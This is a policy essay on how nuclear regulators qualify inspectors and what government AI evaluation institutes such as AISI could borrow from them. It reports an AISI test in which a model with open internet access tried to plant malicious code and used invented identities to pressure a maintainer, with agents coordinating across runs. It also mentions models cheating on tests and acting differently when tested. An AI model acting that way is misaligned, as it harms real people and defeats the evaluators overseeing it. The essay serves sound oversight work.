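The study of factory audits by Short, Toffel and Hugill also found that audit teams with less training or less experience reported fewer violations. This is useful evidence for training, but companies did not assign the teams at random, so better trained teams may have gone to worse factories.

The restaurant figures in *Comparison of Priority Violations in Restaurants Inspected by State and Local Inspectors* are harder to interpret. State inspectors recorded an average of 7.0 priority violations per routine inspection of a complex restaurant, and local inspectors recorded 4.7. State inspectors may have recorded more because they had better training, stricter managers or dirtier restaurants to inspect. A higher count is also not necessarily more accurate, since it may include things that are not violations.

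These studies make it more plausible that training helps nuclear inspectors, but they can't show how much. Factory auditors and restaurant inspectors look for fairly standard problems, while nuclear inspectors need to understand how a fault in one system would affect another. Training could therefore help nuclear inspectors more, or what matters most could be years of experience that no course can replace.

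### The case for cutting inspection by 38 percent

The NRC had to make a large decision about inspection without good measurements of how well inspections detect problems. Congress and the president had told it to make its oversight more efficient. In February 2026, King sent the commissioners a plan that, combined with earlier changes, would cut direct inspection hours by 38 percent. At a typical two-reactor site, they would fall from 2,012 hours a year to about 1,250.

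King's main evidence is that American plants have improved since the current process began in 2000. He cites three trends besides the 60 percent fall in accident precursors. Reactors have had about half as many unplanned shutdowns a year since 2020 as in the first five years, despite a slight recent rise. The average yearly number of findings more serious than green has been about 70 percent lower since 2015 than from 2000 to 2014, and performance indicators worse than green fell by 86 percent between the same periods.

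Some reactors closed during these years, but King says the results are essentially the same for each operating reactor.

The shutdown figures are the most convincing, because unplanned shutdowns are hard to hide and can be counted without an inspection. The drop in serious findings is weaker evidence. King attributes part of it to new thresholds for security findings and much of the rest to modifications that made plants less vulnerable when equipment fails.

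Still, all four measures are very unlikely to have improved this much unless plants had become safer. The NRC (2026) relied on this record when it announced the decision, saying inspectors could now concentrate on what matters most. That is a fair argument for inspecting less, since inspectors have less to find at a plant with fewer faults.

The trends can't show how far the NRC could safely cut inspection. All of the improvement happened while the NRC was inspecting each site for about 2,000 hours a year, and inspection may have contributed to it. King credits better maintenance, new backup equipment and changes to the plants, but licensees may have made some of these improvements because an inspector found a problem or because they expected one to. He accepts that nobody can use these trends to work out exactly how many hours of inspection the NRC needs.

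Core damage is so rare that five years without it would be almost no evidence of whether the NRC had cut too much. If each reactor in a fleet of 100 has a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage a year, the fleet will average one case about every 100 years. If the cuts doubled the risk, the average would become one about every 50 years, but the fleet's chance of getting through the next five years without core damage would fall only from about 95 percent to about 90 percent.

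### Choosing what to cut by counting findings

To decide where to save time, the NRC staff looked at the risk in each area, surveyed inspectors, and counted how many findings each inspection procedure produced per hour. King acknowledges that inspections can be valuable even when they find nothing. But several procedures no longer stand alone in the programme, partly because they had identified few problems. For example, the staff moved the main parts of the flood protection procedure into two others.

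If inspectors check flood barriers every year and report nothing, the barriers may be sound, or the inspectors may not know what a bad seal looks like. The count of findings per hour is the same in both cases, so it can't be used to decide whether to spend less time on the barriers or train the inspectors.

Engineering inspections took one of the largest cuts. These inspections, in which specialists check whether calculations, tests and maintenance support the claim that equipment will work, had averaged 280 hours a year at each site. King proposed an annual inspection of 175 hours. The commissioners, at Chairman Nieh's urging, decided to hold it every three years instead, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process*. That averages about 58 hours a year, roughly a fifth of the old amount. Nieh argued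 that inspectors could sample engineering work through other procedures when necessary.

*Commissioner Marzano's Vote on SECY-26-0014* (2026) approved most of the cuts but supported keeping an annual engineering inspection. Marzano argued that its findings are usually minor because inspectors look for equipment that is close to failing. Recent inspections had found poor maintenance, inadequate tests and weaknesses in how plants manage ageing equipment. A regulator that judged these inspections by the seriousness of their findings would therefore undervalue them. This is a strong argument, but it would support almost any amount of inspection unless someone also estimated how many such problems each extra hour reveals.

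Marzano also objected to the staff's proposal to end the separate team inspection of how well licensees find and fix their own problems and merge it into smaller annual checks. According to Morgan Lewis, this inspection had produced more findings than any other procedure. Marzano feared that the NRC would be slower to notice when a plant's safety culture was getting worse. The Commission kept the team inspection but cut the team from four people to two and changed the frequency to once every three years.

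With fewer inspections, the NRC depends more on licensees to notice their own faults. The Union of Concerned Scientists argued in a submission to the NRC, about an earlier plan to let companies assess their own engineering, that workers often miss hidden faults that NRC inspectors or an accident later reveal. Usually the workers had looked at the equipment and honestly believed it was acceptable. Having the same people check again won't solve this problem.

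### Will the NRC know if it has cut too much?

The NRC can restore inspections if safety gets clearly worse, but some of its new rules will make a decline harder to detect. It has raised the threshold for reporting minor problems and expects fewer green findings as a result. If green findings fall after 2026, the cause could be safer plants, less inspection time, or the higher threshold. The staff argue that the new threshold is clearer and more consistent, which would help, given the regional differences that GAO found. At least one employee formally disagreed with the screening changes, but the NRC has not published the objection.

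White findings will also trigger less extra inspection. The Commission approved another change early in 2026, under which several white results together no longer move a plant from the second level of regulatory response to the third, according to Morgan Lewis. At the Pilgrim plant, white findings led the NRC to look more closely and discover major problems.

The NRC had planned to evaluate its engineering inspections after their first four-year cycle, in 2027. The Commission cancelled that review and will review the new version of the inspections after it has run for 24 months. This saves the staff from evaluating a programme they are about to replace, but leaves the NRC with less to compare the new one with. It could have completed a short version of the first review with little effort.

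The Commission's *Staff Requirements* memorandum of 25 March 2026 also requires the NRC to set up structured refresher training for all regional inspectors. Resident inspectors, who will take over some work from regional specialists, must get initial and refresher training "as needed". Marzano had asked for more, namely a gap analysis to find out what residents would lack in their new tasks.

The commissioners told the staff to "consider" a formal process for assessing whether inspector training works, which left them free to decide against one. The process would include feedback from inspectors and comparisons with other regulators' programmes. Inspectors can say which courses were useful and where they feel unsure, but they can't report the faults they failed to notice. Comparing programmes has a similar weakness, because a regulator could copy another's training without either knowing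 whether it helps inspectors find faults.

### A trial with planted faults

A regulator could get a direct answer by testing plant inspectors the way the industry tests people who look for cracks. It would need a closed plant or a training centre with real equipment, and a realistic set of records. Engineers would introduce 20 faults, such as a blocked drain, a missing bolt on a pipe support, a valve in the wrong position, and a test result that contradicts the calculation it should support. They should leave most of the equipment sound, so that an inspector who reports everything as faulty scores poorly.

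Before any training, every recruit would inspect the site. The regulator would then choose half of them at random to start the qualification programme immediately, while the others did ordinary supervised work for a year before starting. At the end of the year, everyone would inspect the site again with a different set of faults. The second group is essential because people also learn on the job, and a before-and-after comparison alone could not separate that learning from the effect of the courses. The people who mark the results should not know who had the training.

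The number of recruits needed depends on the size of the effect the regulator wants to detect. Suppose people without the training find half the faults, and individual scores have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a ten-point improvement at the usual 5 percent significance level, the regulator needs about 36 people in each group. For a five-point improvement, it needs about 140. The NRC has recently hired too few people for this, so it would have to run the trial with other regulators or spread it over some years.

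A smaller agency could compare two ways of qualifying instead of delaying anyone's training. The NRC, which already has two routes for resident inspectors, could assign recruits to them at random and give everyone the same test at the end. It could also test candidates shortly before they go before the qualification board. If those who passed the board found no more faults in that test than those who failed, the board would be selecting for something other than skill at finding faults, perhaps the ability to talk well about inspections.

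Inspectors will look harder when they know someone has planted faults. The regulator should therefore check the test results against real inspections by sending a second inspector to a random sample of plants. If inspectors who did well in the test also miss fewer faults at real plants, the regulator can trust the test.

A trial for assessors would be cheaper. A few experienced engineers could write a safety case for an imaginary cooling system, leaving out one important fault and including a test done under the wrong conditions and a cost that the licensee should not have counted. Assessors in several countries could review the same document at their desks, before and after training. A regulator could therefore start with this version while it looks for a closed plant.

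## Who evaluates frontier AI models for governments today?

Several governments now employ people to test frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They want to know whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and whether it might act against its operators' wishes. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four experts in London who tried to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax and turned to a custom algorithm when it refused.

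An international network of such institutes has ten members, including the UK, the US, Japan, Singapore and the European Union. The network completed its first guidance on best practice in July 2026, according to AISI (2026). Guidance on how to run an evaluation is useful, but it does not set a standard for who may run one.

### The UK AI Security Institute

The experts in London work for the AI Security Institute (AISI), part of Britain's science and technology department. In June 2023, the department had one AI researcher. By May 2024, the institute had more than 30 technical researchers (AISI, 2024). It now has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, according to AISI. In October 2026, the government promised it another £120 million, but *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* (The Straits Times) does not specify the period this covers.

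AISI recruits from AI companies, universities and non-profit laboratories. Its policy and operations staff include people from the prime minister's office and the national security community. Its pay is high for the British civil service but lower than in the private sector. In August 2026, AISI's advertisement for a research programme manager, *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, listed five salary levels from £65,000 to £145,000, each made up of a base salary and a "technical allowance". At the top level the allowance is £70,395, nearly half the total. The employer's pension contribution of 28.97 percent applies only to the base salary, so it comes to about £21,600 at that level.

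The allowance lets AISI compete for specialists without raising civil service pay in general. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) judge in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI has attracted top technical people despite paying less than companies do. AISI's growth supports this, although headcount does not show how long staff stay.

Applicants for the programme manager's job complete a take-home work test and four interviews, one of which is a detailed discussion of the test. They also need security clearance. The test is a good way to see how someone thinks, but it covers managing research, so an evaluator would need a different one.

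AISI gives staff five days off for learning and an annual training stipend. That compares well with the roughly three days of technical training a year that the NRC requires of its operations inspectors, but AISI staff do not have to use their days to keep their jobs. AISI's job advertisement mentions no examination or sign-off that new staff must complete before they lead work alone. AISI may still have one, since employers rarely include such details in advertisements.

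Some conflict-of-interest rules come with civil service employment. The Civil Service Code requires integrity and objectivity. AISI's direct employees, unlike ONR's inspectors, come under the Business Appointment Rules when they leave. These rules may apply differently to people on secondment to AISI. The advertisement has no information on whether staff may own shares in AI companies or test a former employer's model.

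### Testing by permission

Unlike a British nuclear inspector, AISI has no legal power to demand what it needs, including access to a company's models. Companies have still let it test many models before release, sometimes with the safety filters switched off.

In September 2026, the White House asked American laboratories to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Anthropic declined to submit a model for the second time in a month, according to Kelly (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. AISI regained access after 17 days, Cavanaugh and Camilleri report. A company may release a model within a few weeks of finishing it, so a delay of that length could take up most of the time available for testing.

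In October, the government's AI minister promised to "legislate wherever necessary", according to Eastern Eye's *Kanishka Narayan calls for stronger UK cyber defences against AI threats*. He was speaking about protecting Britain from attacks, and his promise is not a commitment to give AISI a right to test models.

### The American centre

The U.S. AI institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets technical standards but doesn't regulate companies. It was called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, when it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* described the change as "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". By November 2026, the institute had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

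The centre's work goes beyond safety. A March 2026 presentation by NIST (2026) listed among its focus areas spreading American AI at home and abroad, tracking competition with China, and protecting American AI from adversaries. An evaluator there may therefore spend time measuring how far a Chinese model lags behind American ones.

It has far less money than AISI. WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts its funding at about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's. IFP, a think tank, puts the centre's operating budget at $15 million and considers that too small for its tasks. Official figures for the centre's staff and pay are hard to find, but its budget limits how many people it can employ. If each employee cost $250,000 a year, including overheads, $10 million would pay for at most 40 people and $15 million for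 60.

In January 2026, the White House's science director told Congress that the centre "can certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026). In March, the centre invited AI experts to express interest in working there (Smith, 2026, *NIST's CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities*).

The centre's freedom to publish is also in doubt. In June 2026, Senator Budd's office (2026) released a letter to two White House officials about reports that the centre had been told to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. A month later, AISI and the centre published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, so any ban was not total. If the centre could publish only results about foreign models, outsiders could not check its work on American ones.

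### The European Union and Singapore

The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, has the legal powers that AISI lacks. Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand information from companies that make general-purpose models. If the answers are not enough to judge whether a company complies, or if the Commission suspects a serious risk across the EU, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can ask for access to the model, including its source code, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine companies that refuse.

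These powers are closer to a nuclear regulator's, but the Office still needs people who know what to ask for. The EU's voluntary code of practice expects companies to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't define the word in practical terms. An evaluator who can only type questions into a finished chatbot learns much less than one who can switch off its filters or examine how it works inside. Someone at the Office must be able to explain to a company's engineers why typing questions is not enough.

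Singapore's institute is based at Nanyang Technological University and can draw on its researchers. In a joint exercise published in 2025, it led tests of whether AI models leak sensitive information or assist with fraud, while AISI led the cybersecurity tests. Singapore's part covered two models in nine languages and examined how well AI models judge one another's behaviour. Sharing the work made sense because a small institute could not easily employ people who understand fraud and speak all nine languages between them.

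### An evaluation from design to judgement

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test that went wrong in July 2026. Because AISI had to explain what happened, the report reveals more than usual about its evaluators' decisions.

The aim was to compare two "cyber ranges", simulated computer networks on which an AI model practises attacks. In each run, a model worked alone through many steps towards a goal such as finding a protected piece of data. AISI carried out 122 runs in total, using seven models.

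The evaluators wanted to know the most each model could do, so they switched off the companies' filters against cyber misuse and gave the models access to the open internet, which a human attacker would have. Stricter test conditions might have made a dangerous model look harmless. But open access let the models reach real people. AISI had judged this risk acceptable for earlier models, and it admits that it did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

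In some runs, a mistake in the task setup made the task appear impossible to complete within the intended limits. The evaluators also had not instructed the models to avoid deceiving people, because earlier experience had not suggested that this was necessary.

On 25 July, one of the models began acting against real people and organisations. Nobody noticed until 28 July, when AISI's general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI had no system for watching the evaluation as it ran. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert.

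The model, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

The evaluators then had to work out what had happened in all 122 runs. Software scanned the transcripts, which record each step a model took, and experts read them. They had to decide which actions went beyond the task and whether a string of related steps counted as one action or several. They counted 19 actions in ten runs:

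| Model | Runs | Runs with actions beyond the task | Number of such actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The runs were not independent. One agent (a model working on its own in a run) left public messages offering to collaborate, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. A single agent's decision may therefore explain several of the nine runs. The faulty instructions also affected only some of the runs. An inexperienced evaluator might overlook these problems and conclude that Mythos 5 misbehaves 21 percent of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 3 percent.

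AISI avoided this mistake. It concluded that the behaviour was "possible, sustained, and new", but said it could not yet tell how likely the behaviour was elsewhere. It also left open whether the agent knew it was dealing with real people. These conclusions are careful, though AISI was partly judging its own conduct. It plans to have METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, carry out an independent review.

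The institute has since decided that evaluators must justify internet access each time, and it is introducing live monitoring and extra checks that a task can be solved as intended. These measures address the mistakes in this test, but it is harder to recognise when a decision that was reasonable for last year's models has stopped being reasonable.

Ordinary tests need judgement too. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. If a model finds the answer in a file left behind by mistake, the evaluator has to decide whether the result is any evidence of its ability to break into a network. AISI has also found that models can do more when evaluators allow them more computing power, so the limit an evaluator sets partly determines the result.

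Tests also quickly become too easy for new models. At the start of December, AISI published results for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on a cyber test it had expected to use for several months. According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli*, the model solved the test in 5 hours and 18 minutes for about $50. Evaluators may therefore have to design a harder test several times a year, whereas a nuclear inspector can use the same knowledge of pumps for decades.

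### Moving between institutes and laboratories

Many of AISI's senior staff have worked for the companies whose models it tests. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, led OpenAI's governance team. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and its research director, Chris Summerfield, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They probably know better than most outsiders how a company trains a model and what it might leave out of its own safety tests. They also carry the same risk of bias as nuclear inspectors who come from industry.

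The institute also draws leaders from government. Adam Beaumont, its interim director earlier in 2026, came from the intelligence agency GCHQ. By late November the institute had two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, who signed *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

Much less is known about where people go when they leave. In *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*, GovInsider interviewed Peter Wallich, a former senior adviser at AISI who had moved to the Constellation Institute rather than to a laboratory. One person's move doesn't show how common either path is. AISI emphasises where its staff used to work, but it would be more useful to know how many leave each year and how many of them join a company whose models they tested.

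Institutes can also borrow staff from one another, as nuclear regulators do. In an April 2024 agreement, Britain and the United States planned to make it easier for experts to move between their institutes.

### New demand for evaluators

AI laboratories and American states may soon need many more outside evaluators. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to embedding independent evaluators in the company, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to news agency ANI. These evaluators could see models still in development, but the promises are voluntary, so a company could later limit what they see.

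Laws add to the demand. Gizmodo reported in September that California's governor had signed a package of AI bills that includes a registry of auditors. In July, the law firm Morrison Foerster described a new audit requirement for frontier AI in Illinois. A registry's value depends on what auditors must prove to get on it. If it lists firms and not individuals, a firm could qualify based on its best people and send someone less experienced to do the audit.

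Even modest commitments would use up a large part of the available expertise. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that five laboratories each took in four embedded evaluators, and every two evaluators needed one colleague outside the laboratory to check their conclusions. That would require 30 people, equal to nearly a third of AISI's technical staff. Some would probably come from AISI itself, because few other employers have staff who have tested unreleased models.

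Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to help build a British industry of private evaluation firms. AISI would help set the requirements for work on critical infrastructure, and the UK Accreditation Service would certify firms that meet them. This could increase the supply of evaluators in the long run, but at first the firms would compete with AISI for staff. Cavanaugh and Camilleri also warn against overstretching AISI's technical staff, which they call its most critical asset.

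The government may want more from these people. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that oversight by independent experts should be one of four "guardrails" for AI. Britain will lead the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and he hopes its members will sign an agreement on controlling AI that November. Any government that signs will need people who can tell whether a company complies with it.

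## Which parts of nuclear practice could an AI institute use?

Many people who want tighter control of AI point to nuclear power as a model. David Victor, a professor of public policy in San Diego, does so in the Los Angeles Times' *There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (2026). After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, American nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which experts from each company inspect the others' plants. Victor, who sits on its advisory board, wants AI companies to create a similar body. He says the nuclear institute worked because the industry supplied the best experts, and warns that review by people who don't know what to look for "can be worse than nothing".

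Others want the government to do the checking. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American proposal that circulated in November, would place federal examiners permanently inside the leading AI companies, with full access to their models. It cites nuclear plant oversight as one of its precedents, and the examiners would work much like the NRC's resident inspectors. David Robinson, who led the drafting of OpenAI's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, wants laboratories to have layers of redundant safeguards like those of nuclear plants, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-OpenAI engineer says AI needs layers of safety, like nuclear plants*.

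### The argument over the comparison

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many are about arms races, treaties and weapons control. Newer works look at how countries regulate the safety of nuclear power and other hazardous industries. These tend to recommend a single oversight body with deep technical expertise, and some would let private auditors check companies' management and security while public staff carry out the most safety-critical tests. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) calls nuclear energy the most direct parallel to frontier AI among the industries it compares, because both could cause a catastrophe and need liability rules in place before one happens.

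Opponents of the analogy say nuclear technology and AI are too different. *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (Afina and Lewis, 2023) argued that the parallel was distorting the debate about regulation. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that AI is a general-purpose technology, and that the analogy makes people expect too much of international efforts to stop models from spreading. Even Akhil Bhardwaj, who supports nuclear-style scrutiny, concedes in Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* that nuclear materials are easier to count than algorithms and that a nuclear plant is harder to hide than a model.

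In June 2023, the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence* objected that nobody had yet established a credible path from AI to global catastrophe. That objection is less persuasive after a summer in which AI agents broke into real companies, although a break-in is far less serious than a global catastrophe.

These are good arguments against an international agency that tracks AI models as the IAEA tracks uranium. They are weaker arguments against copying the way nuclear regulators prepare their staff. The case for giving evaluators a practical examination depends on whether their job resembles an inspector's in the relevant way, not on whether AI resembles uranium. Hatz also points out that learning why a nuclear policy would fail for AI is useful in itself.

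### How the two jobs differ

Nuclear regulators use qualification to control who may exercise the state's powers, but most AI institutes have few such powers. In the United States, companies decide whether to give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before release, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. An evaluator there can't enter a laboratory uninvited or stop a release.

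Evaluators can still do harm by wrongly reassuring a government that a model is harmless, or by losing control of a test, as AISI did in July 2026. Unlike NRC inspectors, who must never touch a plant's controls, evaluators run the dangerous system themselves. In this respect their job is closer to that of control room operators, whom the NRC also examines.

The US government may gain the power to halt AI work. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would let the commerce secretary suspend work that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk" (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of the bill's two main sponsors was rewriting it and might proceed without the other. Under a rival draft from Anthropic, the government would have to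 ask a federal judge to halt a model (Reuters, *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*). A company fighting such a case would probably challenge the competence of the people who tested its model, so the government would need a record of how they qualified.

The lack of an agreed standard is a harder problem. Helen, the ONR assessor, can compare a safety case with published principles, established good practice and a legal test, but an AI evaluator has much less to compare a model with. The White House keeps its testing framework confidential, and according to the Semafor column *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*, there is little expectation that anyone can truly certify a model as safe. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of methods for auditing AI systems, found more than 28 approaches aimed at 33 different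 qualities. Over 66 percent of the audits were only concepts or proposals, and more than half of the documents did not specify the auditor's role.

Models can also behave differently when they detect a test, as Robinson warns in Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*. A pump cannot do this, although the companies that run them sometimes mislead their assessors.

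An institute can still examine its staff on whether they can tell if a test result is valid. Experts can often agree on that, though they disagree about whether a given model is safe enough to release. For example, examiners can fairly fail a candidate who overlooks that a model succeeded only because someone had left the answer in a file.

### How quickly would a qualification go out of date?

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, estimates that the length of task AI models can reliably complete on their own, measured by the time a person would need, has been doubling "roughly every four months". At that rate, it would double six times in the 24 months that the NRC allows for qualification, a 64-fold increase. A trainee who started when models could manage 12-hour tasks would qualify when they could manage tasks of 768 hours, or about 19 working weeks.

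This calculation depends heavily on the doubling time. Under the earlier trend that Anthropic gives, a doubling every seven months, the factor would be about 11. The company accepts that the curve may flatten, though it thinks this unlikely. METR was also already near the limit of what it could measure with its existing tasks. The examples come from software, so they don't show how fast models improve in other fields, such as laboratory biology.

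An evaluator who understands experimental design or virology today will still understand it in two years, so her knowledge doesn't go out of date 64 times over either. Her familiarity with particular tests and tools does age, as does her sense of which precautions are enough. AISI's decision to allow open internet access relied on a judgement about precautions that had gone out of date, since open access had been acceptable with earlier models.

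### Competences, authority and examinations

A competence list based on tasks shows managers which skills are missing and which depend on a single person. AI institutes need one at least as much as nuclear regulators do, because a few dozen people may have to cover biology, network security, statistics and the behaviour of models. They should base it on the steps of an evaluation and update it every few months instead of every three years. The IAEA's suggested technical levels rely heavily on degrees and years of experience, and would suit AI institutes badly because nobody has 20 years' experience of testing AI agents. Managers should instead rate people on the work they have done.

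Granting authority in stages is probably the easiest practice to transfer. In nuclear regulation, it keeps trainees from making decisions they are not ready for. An AI institute has the same problem but would have to tie the stages to different decisions. A British nuclear inspector's full warrant confers legal powers, while the risky decisions in an institute are whether to connect a model to the internet, switch off its filters, or tell a minister that it is harmless.

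A practical board tests whether someone can do the work, not just whether they have completed courses. An AI institute could run a better one than the NRC does, for less money. It wouldn't need a closed plant, because an examiner can copy the transcript of a real evaluation, insert a mistake, and see whether the candidate finds it. Finding examiners is difficult, because in a small team the people who know the subject best may be the candidate's supervisor and closest colleague. The board therefore needs at least one member from outside.

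Keeping qualifications current through recent practice also matters more for AI than for nuclear plants. The NRC lets a cybersecurity inspector stay qualified with one inspection every three years. By the four-month estimate, that is long enough for nine doublings. An institute should renew qualifications based on the evaluations an assessor has recently worked on rather than hours of training, and set its deadlines in months.

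### Paying specialists and borrowing them

AISI has gone further than the NRC to compete with company salaries, since its technical allowance can make up nearly half of a person's pay. Institutes can learn most from the NRC's mistake of paying bonuses without a way to judge whether they worked. They should record why candidates decline offers and how long staff who receive an allowance stay. An institute could also reserve part of the allowance for staff authorized to lead evaluations, so that specialists can earn more without becoming managers. But examiners might then hesitate to fail a colleague whose pay depended on the result.

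Nearly every institute will have to borrow experts, because none can employ a specialist in every kind of attack or weapon. The NRC's rule that a qualified inspector leads and outside specialists support her would work well for them. Finding neutral specialists is harder for an AI institute than for a nuclear regulator, which can borrow a welding expert from a firm with no interest in the plant. Only a few companies build frontier models, so an engineer on loan from one of them would be testing either her employer's model or a competitor's. Victor also argues in the Los Angeles Times that few companies will want to lend key employees or risk losing their intellectual property.

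Universities, other institutes and non-profit evaluators are safer sources of borrowed experts, but laboratories may be among their paying clients. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) calls it a serious conflict of interest when the same people act as auditors and consultants. According to Reuters, Anthropic's draft bill would let laboratories pay the evaluators who assess them, provided the payment did not depend on the outcome. That condition does not address an evaluator's hope of being hired again. An institute should therefore ask borrowed experts who else has paid them in the past year, and keep them away from those companies' models.

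### Closeness to companies and outside review

The NRC's ten-year limit for resident inspectors would have no effect at AI institutes that are only a few years old. But the loss of independence it guards against will become a real problem if evaluators start working inside laboratories. Victor thinks the embedded evaluators that Anthropic's chief executive has proposed lack the independence they need. A limit based on the number of models tested would make more sense than one based on years. For instance, after leading the tests of three successive models from one company, an evaluator could hand over to a colleague, who would repeat a few of the tests before reading the first evaluator's conclusions.

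Rotating evaluators can't protect an institute that needs a company's permission to test that company's next model. Every evaluator there, including a newcomer, has a reason to write gently about the current one. A legal right of access would help more. In 2025, two senators proposed making tests compulsory and requiring developers to hand over code, training data and models on request, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

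Outside review is meant to catch weaknesses that an organisation doesn't see in itself. The IAEA's review teams compare a regulator with published standards, but no equivalent standards exist for AI institutes. Instead, two or three evaluators from another institute could analyse a sample of old transcripts without seeing the original conclusions, then compare their own conclusions with them. This would also test technical judgement, which the IAEA's teams rarely have time to do.

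Secrecy makes such reviews harder, but an institute could publish what its evaluators must be able to do and keep the examination cases secret. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) notes that the American government has long published the thresholds that its export rules apply to companies while keeping its methods of assessment classified. For any body that countries later create to accredit evaluators, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends letting several governments appoint and remove board members, and giving many of the seats to people from outside both the AI and auditing industries.

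### A design for a team of 12

Suppose a country sets up an institute with 12 staff. (Everything in this example is invented.) It has a head of testing, three cyber evaluators, two biologists, two specialists in model behaviour, two engineers who build the test systems, a statistician, and an officer who handles security and contact with companies.

The head lists the tasks in an evaluation and uses examples of people's work to rate everyone on the IAEA's scale of Basic, Medium and High. The same person can count towards several tasks.

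| Competence | Needed at Medium or High | Has | Shortfall | Of these, at High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designing cyber tests | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Judging biological misuse | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Detecting that a model is behaving differently under test | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Containing and monitoring live tests | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Statistics and experimental design | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Writing conclusions for ministers | 4 | 4 | 0 | 2 |

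The statistician can teach two colleagues enough to close the largest gap, and an engineer can train a cyber evaluator to monitor live tests. Nobody is rated High at detecting changed behaviour, so the institute borrows a researcher from abroad for six months. The specialist rated Medium leads that work, and the other specialist, a recent recruit, learns from that colleague and the borrowed researcher. The last column shows that in every skill except writing, the institute either has no expert or would have none after one resignation, which training won't fix quickly.

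It then sets three levels of authority.

| Level | May do alone | May not do alone | How staff reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised evaluator | Run existing tests on a sealed network, read transcripts | Change a test or report a conclusion | Two-week induction |
| Independent evaluator | Design tests, run them on a sealed network, sign the results | Connect a model to the internet or advise ministers | Three observed evaluations and a board, usually within three months |
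| Lead evaluator | Lead a team, supervise borrowed experts, sign the final report | Allow internet access, which takes two leads | Two evaluations as deputy and a second board, usually within nine months |

At first the institute has no leads who could examine anyone, so it asks evaluators from two other institutes to examine its first three.

Maya, a cyber evaluator, goes before the board after ten weeks. She has three hours to review a file on a new model that broke into a practice network in 12 of 40 runs. Its predecessor broke in in 4 of 40, and the draft report concludes that the capability has tripled. The company plans to release the model in six days.

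The examiners have planted two flaws. In seven of the 12 successful runs, the model read the password from a file that an earlier run had left on the server. If it would have failed all seven without the file, its true score is 5 of 40, or 12.5 percent, hardly better than its predecessor's 10 percent. If it would have succeeded anyway, the score is still 30 percent. The new model also had only half as much computing time as the old one, so even 30 percent may be too low. Maya should withdraw the claim that the capability has tripled, clean the server, equalise the computing time and run the test again. If she deletes the seven runs and reports 5 of 33, she has spotted the first flaw but not understood that the remaining runs still can't show whether the capability has tripled.

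The board then tells her that one run has contacted an address outside the test network. She should stop every run, preserve the logs, call a lead and find out who owns the address. Next, an examiner playing a company manager phones her and asks her to soften the report. She can offer to correct factual errors, but should record the call and refer any other request to a lead.

The three board members, one of them from another institute, mark the candidate separately before they confer. She can't pass if she misses the password file or lets the runs continue after the outside contact. Most of the file she reviews is sound, so she also loses marks if she objects to everything. Finally, they ask her whether the government should press for a delay. They have no correct answer to compare hers with, so they mark only whether she separates the results from her own opinion.

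To renew her authority, Maya must have worked on two evaluations in the past six months, including one of a model released in that time. She must also find the flaws in a new one-day exercise. If she does not meet both requirements, perhaps after parental leave, she works under supervision for one evaluation and then tries the exercise again.

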